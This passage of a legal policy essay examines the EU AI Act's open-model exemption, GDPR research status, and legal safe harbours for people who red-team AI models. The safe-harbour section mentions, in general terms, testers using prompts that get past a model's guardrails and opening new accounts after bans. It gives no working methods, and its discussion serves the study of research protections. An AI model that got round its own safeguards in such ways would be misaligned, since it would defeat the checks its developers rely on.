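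C also has to consider the consequences of misjudging whether the exemption applies. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies that build on C's model have a formal right to complain about C, but the guidelines mention no such right for photographers.

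### Is openness a fair exchange?

The best argument for the exemption is that an open model is more useful to the public than paperwork filed with a regulator. Researchers can test the weights for bias or memorised pictures without the developer's permission. A small company or a hospital can run the model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. Without the exemption, the paperwork would also burden small groups most, and they might not publish as a result. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques".

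Critics accuse companies of "open-washing" when they claim credit for openness but withhold the most important parts. The criticism has some merit here. The exemption rests on the assumption in Recital 102 that publishing weights, architecture and instructions for use ensures a high level of transparency. But the documentation that an open provider may skip covers the training process, testing and energy consumption, which can't be determined from the weights. OpenAI can keep this information private for gpt-oss-120b and still qualify. Requiring the training data or a full account of the training as well would fit the exemption's reasoning better, but fewer companies would use it, and some would probably stop releasing weights.

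Few companies are likely to open a model just to get the exemption. A lab that has spent millions on training can afford to write the documentation, and probably has most of the information already. Companies have much stronger commercial reasons for a free release, which can attract customers and make it harder for rivals to charge for something similar. The exemption would be worth abusing if it also covered the copyright duties or models with systemic risk, which is a good reason not to widen it.

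## Data protection law and research defined by its method

The photographer owns the copyright in her pictures, but the people in them also have rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, as are many of the messages customers type into C's chatbot. A body that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller", so N is the controller of its dataset, and C is the controller of its training data and chat logs.

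The GDPR relaxes several of a controller's duties for scientific research. Whether C qualifies depends mostly on how it does the work. Unlike EU copyright law, the GDPR doesn't limit this treatment to particular kinds of organisation, and launching a product doesn't end it, whereas it would under the AI Act.

### What research status gives

A controller may not normally reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Suppose a company stores chats so that customers can return to them, and later wants to search them for signs that its chatbot gives bad advice. The company would ordinarily have to compare the two purposes, considering what its customers expected and how sensitive their messages are. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advises in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data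 for scientific research purposes* (2026) that the company can skip this comparison if the new purpose is scientific research, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible.

C still needs a legal basis for the new use, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customers' interests do not override. It can often rely on the basis it had when it collected the data. Researchers may also keep personal data for longer, including for later projects that build on the first one, and can ask people to consent to a whole area of research before they know the exact project.

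Research status also limits some individual rights. Suppose a man in one of the photographer's pictures asks N to delete it. N may refuse only if deletion would probably make its research impossible or seriously impair it, and removing one photograph among billions is unlikely to do that. N would have a better argument if other scientists needed an unchanged dataset to check published results. If he instead objects to N using the picture, N may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB thinks this can include a private body's research for its own legitimate interests, if these coincide with a public interest.

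In return, Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if it is good enough for their purpose. If it isn't, they must use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, unless the research strictly requires directly identifying data. They may also need independent ethical review, confidentiality agreements or a secure computing environment. These rules suit medical records better than photographs, because it is hard to replace a face with a code and still have a useful picture.

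C does not need research status to train a commercial model on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to national delegations, points out that data protection authorities have already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. Research status is more useful to C for reusing data it already holds, especially its chat logs.

### The six factors

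The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, so a company can qualify even if it hopes to profit. But the EDPB warns that the term may not be stretched "beyond its common meaning", and its draft guidelines list six factors for deciding whether a project is genuinely scientific:

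- Method: the team works systematically by the standards of its field, usually by testing a hypothesis. Exploratory work can have a stated objective instead.
- Ethics: the team follows the ethical standards of its field, including respect for human autonomy, accountability and oversight.
- Verifiability and transparency: the team aims for results that others can check, opens its methods, data and conclusions to criticism, and shares its results now or later.
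- Autonomy and independence: qualified researchers choose the questions and methods without undue pressure, and are free to publish.
- Objectives: the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, although it may also serve commercial interests.
- Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If it misses any of them, the controller has to justify the claim that it is research and be able to prove it. Each factor the project meets strengthens the claim, but the draft sets no minimum. The controller needs evidence of its purpose in either case, whereas the Hamburg court left it to Kneschke to prove company influence over LAION.

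The EDPB applies the factors to three invented companies. One, a drug company running a clinical trial for a rare disease, qualifies because it hires vetted researchers, submits their plan to an ethics committee and publishes the results in a journal. Another, a retailer that studies its customers' purchases to plan its marketing, does not qualify because its own marketing staff do the work, they share nothing, and the only aim is to benefit the company.

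The third company, a start-up called GSPM AI, wants to study bias in generative models. It applies for a grant from a foundation that requires ethical review and public results, forms a team with a university and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. GSPM AI qualifies and may use the results commercially.

This example is of limited help to a large lab, because outside institutions vouch for nearly everything GSPM AI does. C would pay for its own study, employ the scientists and perhaps choose the ethics reviewers. Under the draft, researchers inside a company can be independent, but it doesn't explain how much control their employer may keep. It quotes an EU charter that recognises that management, budgets and intellectual property can limit researchers' freedom. C could therefore probably assign its scientists a topic, but they would hardly be independent if a product manager could block a paper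 because of its conclusions.

The reference to qualifications could also cause problems for amateurs. LAION's Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher, might have struggled in 2021 to show a scientific record in machine learning. But the draft is fairly flexible, since it accepts proven experience in place of a doctorate and allows unqualified people to work under a qualified supervisor.

According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the EDPB published the draft on 16 April 2026 and invited comments until 25 June. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by the start of December. CIPL (2026), a think tank partly funded by companies, welcomed the guidance because national authorities have interpreted the research rules in different ways.

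A likely objection to the proposed statutory definition of research is that it may exclude studies that repeat earlier work. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asks legislators to include basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. A team that repeats an experiment may apply nothing new, but it can show whether the first result was right. The draft's wording on contribution probably covers such work, though legislators could easily make this explicit in the final version.

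### Open findings and restricted data

N might expect to do well under the six factors because it gives its dataset to everyone. The EDPB accepts that running a research database can count as scientific research. It also accepts that preparatory work, such as extracting, filtering and labelling data, can count if that work has a clear scientific objective. The Hamburg judges took a similar view, that collecting data can be a step in research.

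But the draft also describes how a research database should control access. In its example, a public agency holds pupils' grades and teachers' notes on pupils' wellbeing, but not pupils' names. Qualified researchers submit a detailed plan, work remotely in a secure system and make their results public. They can download aggregate figures but no personal data.

N lets anyone use its dataset for any purpose. The Hamburg courts counted LAION's free release in its favour, but a data protection authority might see the same release as a lack of safeguards. The transparency factor mainly concerns methods and results. According to the EDPB, publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent.

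N could publish its methods and findings openly but give the links to the pictures only to approved researchers. That would better protect the people in the pictures, but it would also remove some of the openness that helped LAION in the copyright case and make the dataset much less useful to small companies.

### The dispute over a statutory definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), covers "any research which can also support innovation" that adds to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge in new ways. The research must follow ethical standards and aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but it may also further a commercial interest.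 The definition does not expressly require a systematic method, independence or verifiable results.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advised legislators to move the sentence about commercial interests to the recitals. The Council, which represents the national governments, then rewrote the proposal several times. Its first draft seems to have dropped the definition and relied on a longer recital. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) says in that recital that research status should depend on objective characteristics and not solely on what the controller declares.

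The Cambridge Analytica case supports that warning. The political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app described as a research tool. The claim was easy to believe because the app's developer was a psychologist at the University of Cambridge.

Several governments still wanted a definition, and the Council's presidency reintroduced one in April 2026, drawing on the EDPB's new draft guidelines. The May version, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), requires researchers to work autonomously and independently and aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing. They must also generate or complement scientific knowledge, follow the methods and ethical standards of their field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. The statement about commercial interests is now in a recital.

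Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance. This probably matters little for commercial research, because the May definition does not exclude research done for profit. The definition's structure matters more, because it reads as a list of requirements, whereas a project can miss a factor under the EDPB's draft guidelines and still qualify. A lab that keeps its results secret could therefore fail to qualify even if it meets every other requirement. The recital softens this slightly by allowing limits on publication to protect trade secrets and intellectual property.

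The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The presidency had continued to revise the text after May, so the agreed wording may differ from the May version. In late November, Science Europe welcomed the progress on the definition but asked for further amendments.

The European Parliament had no position when Rijo (2026) covered the Council's agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, and Marina Kaljurand, from the centre-left, lead Parliament's work on the proposal. Their joint draft in June left the Commission's definition of research largely unchanged, but they have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla follows the OECD's standard description of research and development. Kaljurand would remove the sentence about commercial interests and limit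 research to autonomous work in the public interest.

Other members disagree about AI in particular. Wyber, who writes for a group representing researchers, universities and libraries, describes amendments confirming that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Amendments from the far left and far right would exclude AI development and training from scientific research altogether. This would be a poor way to control companies like C, and it could deny research status to a university that trains a small model to find out why models memorise personal data, a question privacy regulators would like answered.

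For now, the GDPR's existing articles and recital 159 apply, and the EDPB's draft is the most detailed official guide to them. The eventual definition may also influence other laws. Wyber mentions copyright law, which refers to research without defining it.

### The British definition

The UK has already defined scientific research in its version of the GDPR. The definition, added by section 67 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development and applied research count if they meet the same test. Public health studies must also be in the public interest.

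The House of Lords had voted to apply a public interest test to all scientific research, partly because some members feared that AI companies would use the exemption to train their products. The House of Commons removed that requirement. The Act therefore relies mainly on the word "reasonably" to limit the exemption, which at least prevents a company from qualifying just by calling a project science.

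C has a better chance of qualifying in Britain than under the Council's May definition, especially for work it does not publish. A British regulator could treat secrecy as evidence against C, but section 67 does not require publication. This differs rather oddly from British copyright law. If C's scientists analyse news articles for a commercial product, they cannot use the copyright exception in section 29A, but the same project may count as scientific research under data protection law.

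### Three projects at C

Suppose C uses personal data in three ways. First, it trains its paid model on web pages and old chats. Second, its scientists study how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, with outside ethical review, and publish a paper. Third, its product team gives two groups of subscribers slightly different chatbots to see which group cancels less often, and keeps the result internal.

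| Factor | Training the paid model | Published safety study | Unpublished product experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Probably met | Met | Met if the comparison is well designed |
| Ethics | Uncertain without independent review | Met | Doubtful |
| Verifiability and transparency | Not met if C keeps its methods secret | Met | Not met |
| Autonomy and independence | Doubtful | Met if the scientists are free to publish | Not met |
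| Objectives | Doubtful | Met | Not met |
| Contribution | Possibly met | Met | Possibly met |

The safety study should benefit from the presumption, even if C hopes that a safer chatbot will attract more customers. C's bigger problem is that the chats contain health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Research status alone does not allow C to use it, so C would need its customers' explicit consent or a law that authorises the research. The GDPR's exception for information that people have manifestly made public would not cover private chats.

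The product experiment is similar to the retailer's analysis. C's method may be much better, since C can assign subscribers to the two groups at random and measure the difference properly. But a careful experiment is still unlikely to qualify when nobody outside the company can check it and its only aim is to keep subscribers from cancelling.

Training the paid model is harder to classify because it combines several kinds of work. C's engineers may run hundreds of small experiments to learn which data and designs work best, and some of these could be excellent science. The long final run mostly applies what they have learned. A regulator would probably assess these activities separately, because duties under the GDPR depend on the purpose of each use of data. C might get research status for the experiments it publishes and rely on its legitimate interests for the final run, where all the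 ordinary duties would apply.

### Does secrecy matter more than profit?

C's wish to make money does not weaken the safety study on any of the six factors. But if C's lawyers stop the paper because the findings are embarrassing, the study becomes weaker on three of them: outsiders cannot verify the results, the scientists were evidently not free to publish, and society has learned nothing.

A project's claim to be research fails when profit is its only aim, as it was for the retailer. Such projects are usually secret, since a company that wants only a commercial advantage has little reason to share what it learns. Secrecy is a more useful warning sign than a profit motive, partly because a regulator can more easily check whether a paper exists than establish why a company funded a project.

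The outcome is less clear when a lab planned to publish and then changed its mind. The EDPB considers the researchers' aims and allows them to share results later, so the study would not obviously stop being research when lawyers intervened. A regulator would want to know whether C had really intended to publish and who could prevent publication. C could strengthen its case by publishing its research plan before anyone opens the chat logs and by giving its scientists a contractual right to publish.

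A paper may also reveal too little. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave many test scores but left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. To protect trade secrets, the draft guidelines do not require a company to disclose everything, but they do call for its methods and data to be open to criticism. Other scientists could not have used the report to check how OpenAI trained GPT-4, so it would be weak evidence that the training itself was scientific research.

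Publication doesn't make up for poor ethics either. In 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect what they wrote. The researchers published the experiment in a leading journal in 2014. Its method was systematic and its subject scientifically interesting, but Facebook had not asked those users to take part, and the journal later published an expression of concern about consent. Under the EDPB's draft, Facebook would have to explain why the experiment should still count as scientific research.

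A company could try to exploit the factors by hiring qualified staff, appointing a friendly ethics board and publishing a minor paper about data it mainly wants for a product. This is harder than setting up a nonprofit, and the public gets the paper. The presumption of compatibility covers only the research, so if C later wants to train its product on the same chats, it has to justify that use separately. But C may use the study's findings in the product immediately, and those findings could be all it wanted.

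The preference for openness is hardest to apply to dangerous findings. If C's scientists discover a reliable way to make the chatbot help someone build a weapon, they should not publish the method. The EDPB mentions publication only as an example of sharing results with other parties, and its list of legitimate limits on access does not look exhaustive. C could reasonably argue that it meets the transparency factor by publishing a summary and giving the full results to a regulator and to independent experts who can check them.

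## Legal protection for safety researchers

C's scientists can test its chatbot whenever they like, and the AI Act mostly does not apply to such testing until C starts to use or supply the system. An outsider looking for the same flaws usually has to open a customer account and accept C's terms, which may forbid the tests. A safe harbour would help her. It is a promise or rule that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban her if she keeps to stated conditions. Most proposals would cover her if she acts in good faith, whether or not she is paid.

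### What an outside tester risks

The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers. One case is public because the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, had written about it with Gary Marcus. Southen found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open another account. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they need the same model.

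A company can also sue for breach of contract. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 licence ended if a user brought an intellectual property claim over the model's outputs. A photographer who wanted to test whether a model had memorised her pictures would have had to consider such terms beforehand.

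The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. Both prosecutors and companies can enforce it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to open a file do not break the law just by opening it for a forbidden reason. A tester who only types questions into a chatbot therefore has a good defence, even if the terms prohibit those questions. Her defence is weaker if she uses the chatbot again after the company has told her to stop using it.

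Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A company could argue that its model's safeguards are such a measure. Violations are normally a civil matter, but they are criminal if committed wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a paid tester faces a greater risk of prosecution than a professor.

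It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. The lawsuits and legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media research. Their account of how researchers feel about testing AI is based on informal conversations with people who had done such testing, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None protected the full range of safety research. Several offered bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, and some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They did not cover chatbots that give racist or dangerous answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had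 acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing their rules, and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three companies.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still unclear. The word "academic" again raises the question of who is doing the research, and a freelance tester could reasonably wonder whether she is covered.

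The paper proposes that companies make two separate promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue or threaten a researcher who followed its policy for reporting flaws. The company would treat her testing as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under the DMCA and waive its terms of use for that research only. If somebody else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

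A promise not to sue does not stop a moderator or an automatic filter from closing a researcher's account, so the authors also want a technical safe harbour. Under it, the company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it closed by mistake. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and could not restrict a study because the results might be bad for business.

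In return, researchers would accept duties that already apply in computer security:

- They test only the systems that the company's policy covers.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They do not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
- They do not go looking for other people's data. If they come across some, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

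Anyone can meet these duties, regardless of employer. But a company cannot always tell whether suspicious prompts came from a researcher or a criminal. A court can decide this later with the full record, but a company has to decide as the prompts arrive. Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbours would not help criminals, because protection depends on how the person behaved. That argument is convincing for the legal promise but less so for the technical one, since a criminal posing as a researcher can use the account until somebody finds out.

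They propose that universities, public bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. The approving body would receive access keys from the company and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A company that did not want to share the approval decision could instead let researchers appeal suspensions. Both methods take the final decision away from the company's own staff, provided the appeal is independent.

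Neither safe harbour would protect a tester from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in certain countries whatever the reason, and the authors want governments to address these cases. In June 2024, three of them took the argument to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They pointed out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

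### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress adopts those it recommends. In 2023, someone petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. By August 2024, two of its supporters, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, were asking for an exemption covering good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI in general, not only its security and safety, according to a note of their meeting with the Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

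The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, agreed that trustworthy AI mattered. But she found that the harms researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research.

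HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives another reason, which is that the Office saw too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, had supported the petition but still called the result a partial victory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office also decided that common research methods, such as using prompts that get past a model's guardrails or opening a new account after a ban, do not by themselves break section 1201.

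The Office was probably right about bans, because C could have closed a researcher's account even if the researcher had an exemption from section 1201. The Office's point about evidence is harder on researchers, because people who abandon a project out of caution rarely leave a record of it. The Office's reading of section 1201 is reassuring, but it does not bind the courts or protect anyone from contract claims or the CFAA.

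The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the current round of petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and new exemptions would take effect in October 2027. Petitions closed on 24 August 2026, so anyone who wanted an exemption for AI research and missed that date will probably have to wait until the 2030 round.

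Security researchers are in a better position. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists their exemption, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs fuller review. The security exemption helps an AI tester who finds a way into other customers' accounts, but it is much less useful to one who finds that a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

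### Company promises and state laws

Companies can protect researchers without waiting for legislators. In February 2025, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour whose definition of good faith closely follows the US Justice Department's but adds harm to IBM itself. Testers must work in a way designed to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A lawyer might ask whether bad publicity counts as harm to IBM. It probably shouldn't, because the clause is about how testers carry out their work, but the question doesn't arise under the Justice Department's definition. IBM's policy also covers only security flaws.

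The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers broader protection. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model with systemic risk or publishing what they find. The evaluators have to follow conditions much like those that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The protection is weaker because the developer still chooses the evaluators, although it has to publish its criteria for choosing them.

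On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, meant it to build on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research. After a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, Cohen and Sherrets had already argued in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that AI developers could adapt the way security teams handle reports of flaws.

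With a standard text, companies don't have to write their own and researchers don't have to compare dozens of policies. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting tests, though this doesn't make the text any worse. But the text protects researchers only against companies that have adopted it, and it is unclear how many leading model developers have, so researchers still have to check each developer's policy before they start.

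American states have passed several laws on powerful AI models without adding such protection. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers. None makes researchers liable for anything, but none has a safe harbour for authorised security research done with the help of an AI model.

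The Disclose.io review is mainly about people who use a model to test other systems. It argues that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives a developer one more reason to refuse a suspicious-looking request, even from someone with permission to do the work. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and the laws cover only disasters, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Still, filters that block such requests would also affect someone testing the model itself, whose prompts may look at least as alarming. Connecticut's law is the most carefully worded because it defines a cyberattack as requiring unauthorised access. Disclose.io recommends that definition to other states, but points out that it does not stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

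### Good faith in place of a non-commercial purpose

The usual definition of good faith comes from computer security. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harming people, and what the researcher learns must be "used primarily to promote security or safety".

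The difference between "solely" and "primarily" matters to a hybrid lab. The researcher must have only one purpose when she accesses the computer, but her findings can have a secondary use, such as earning a fee or improving a product. Section 29A of the UK's copyright act is stricter because the research itself must have a non-commercial purpose.

The 2022 policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. Because the policy refers to security flaws, HackerOne asked the Justice Department in April 2024 for a similar policy on AI trustworthiness research, according to HackerOne's *Public Policy*. Longpre and colleagues would extend the definition to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally prohibits.

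Suppose a university group tests C's chatbot for dangerous medical advice, reports its findings to C and publishes them after 90 days. The group clearly acts in good faith under the wider definition. But a professor who posts a serious flaw online without telling C may not meet that definition, even if she has no financial interest in the result. Her academic position is not enough, because she has to show that she tried to avoid harm.

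A freelance tester who finds the same flaw and collects C's advertised reward also qualifies, but what she does to get the money can disqualify her. She would not qualify if she threatened to publish the flaw unless C paid her more, because HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* expressly excludes research done for extortion. Nor would she qualify if she sold the flaw to a stranger who wants to exploit it, because that does nothing for safety.

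An evaluator paid by the lab it tests hardly needs a safe harbour, because it has the lab's permission. It can act in good faith and still produce a report that nobody should rely on, for example if the lab chose the questions and can block publication. Longpre and colleagues mention the well-known conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose their own auditors. Good faith is a sensible test for deciding whether to punish a tester, but readers deciding whether to believe her need to know who paid for the work and who could have stopped the report.

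A rival lab is a harder case. Suppose C tests a competitor's chatbot, finds a flaw, reports and publishes it, and then fixes the same weakness in its own model. C benefits commercially, but its fix also makes chatbots safer. IBM's version of the definition supports C because it covers the safety of the tested system's whole class of services. C should qualify if its real reason for testing was to find flaws.

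A dispute in August 2025 shows how unclear the line between safety research and commercial work can be. Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding and safety topics. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies accepted that rivals may test each other's models for safety, and later that month they published the results of tests they had agreed on in advance.

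The photographer may be worse off than C. She harms nobody by testing whether a model reproduces her pictures, but she probably wants the evidence for a lawsuit, so it is doubtful that her use would be "primarily" for safety. When The New York Times sued OpenAI with examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles, OpenAI accused it of hacking the product to get them. A safe harbour written for safety research could easily leave out people who test a model to enforce their own rights.

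### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, takes almost the opposite approach. Article 40 requires very large platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, as defined in the EU copyright directive, and be independent of commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

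| Tester | Good faith | Non-commercial purpose, as in section 29A | Vetted under Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group with a public grant | Yes, if it reports flaws responsibly | Yes | Yes |
| Freelance tester who collects rewards | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Evaluator paid by the lab it tests | Yes | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Rival lab that publishes a flaw | Yes, if it was looking for flaws | No | No |

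Article 40 would therefore exclude many of the people who know most about AI flaws, including scientists at competing labs. It would also exclude Southen, who had no university post when he tested Midjourney. N might count as a research organisation, but it controls C and would struggle to show that it is independent of commercial interests. A university team with an industrial sponsor has to disclose the funding and may have to persuade the regulator that the sponsor does not influence the study.

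A second route covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers outside research organisations, including people at nonprofits, can use it, but they must also be independent of commercial interests. So a journalist or campaigner may get access where a security consultant would not.

Article 40's strictness is easier to defend because it forces companies to hand researchers information that can include trade secrets and people's private behaviour. After Cambridge Analytica, legislators had good reason to worry about who asks for it. A safe harbour for AI testers gives them only the access an ordinary customer has, and stops the company from punishing them for how they used it. A regulator should check someone's independence before giving her access to a company's files, but that check seems unnecessary for someone who wants to report that a chatbot gave her a dangerous answer.

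Article 40 is also enforceable, unlike a voluntary promise. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines, so releasing a language model does not by itself bring a developer under it.

### How companies could abuse good faith

The easiest way to abuse legal protection for safety researchers is to copy a rival's model and call the copying research. A lab could send a competitor's chatbot millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. If the competitor objected, the lab could say it was studying how safely the chatbot behaves.

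A duty to disclose flaws would not catch C, because it will certainly find a few flaws to report among millions of answers, and could even publish a decent paper. Limiting how the answers can be used works much better. Longpre and colleagues would waive a company's terms only for the research itself, so the usual ban on building competing products would still apply to C's training. A company could spell this out by requiring testers to delete the answers once others have checked the results, and by banning the use of the answers to train a commercial model. A university could still train a small model on the answers to learn whether such copying works, as long as nobody sold the model.

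Limits on use are hard to enforce, though, because the competitor can count C's questions but cannot see what C does with the answers. Vetting would help, because a reviewer who had approved 5,000 questions would ask why C had sent 5 million.

A developer can also describe product work as safety research. Suppose C's product team wants to learn which harmless requests a rival's chatbot refuses, so that C can advertise a chatbot that refuses fewer of them. The team calls this a study of refusal behaviour and asks for a researcher's account.

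A limit on use is less helpful here, because improving safety and improving the product are often the same thing. If C could never use what it learned, it would have to leave a flaw in its own chatbot after finding it in someone else's. Requiring disclosure is a better check, because the team would have to tell its rival what it found and eventually publish it, and a product team has little wish to do either. The European Data Protection Board's six factors would also count against the study, because nobody outside C could check the results.

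Independent vetting is less reliable at catching product work mislabelled as research than at catching copying, because a good writer can make a product study sound like science. Reviewers could ask who chose the research question and who will see the results first. But a freelance tester who has found a serious flaw cannot wait six weeks for a committee. It would make more sense to require advance approval only for competitors and very large tests, and to judge everyone else afterwards by what they did.

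## Other ways to draw the line

Good faith is one of several alternatives to separating research from business. American patent judges consider whether an experiment serves the experimenter's institution, and export officials consider whether scientists mean to publish. California and New York regulate AI developers by size. An Indian government committee has proposed letting every developer copy freely and charging those who later make money.

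### A university's research as its business

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention. American judges have recognised an exception for experiments since 1813, but Congress has never added a general one to the patent statute.

The physicist John Madey owned two patents on equipment for free-electron lasers. In 1989 he moved his laboratory from Stanford to Duke University. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997 after a dispute, and he resigned the next year. Duke kept using some of the equipment, and he sued. The trial judge accepted Duke's experimental-use defence, partly because a university policy described Duke as dedicated to teaching and research.

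In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, rejected that reasoning. It limited the defence to use "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The defence does not cover use that furthers the user's "legitimate business", which for a university includes educating students, raising its status and attracting grants. Duke's non-profit status did not determine whether the defence applied, and Duke had the burden of proving it.

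Hardly any organised research passes this test. Cai's article on the case, *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that the court had "practically eliminated" the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) thought the judges were wrong to describe university research as a competition for prestige, students and grants. He has a point, since it is hard to think of a laboratory that neither teaches anyone nor improves its university's reputation.

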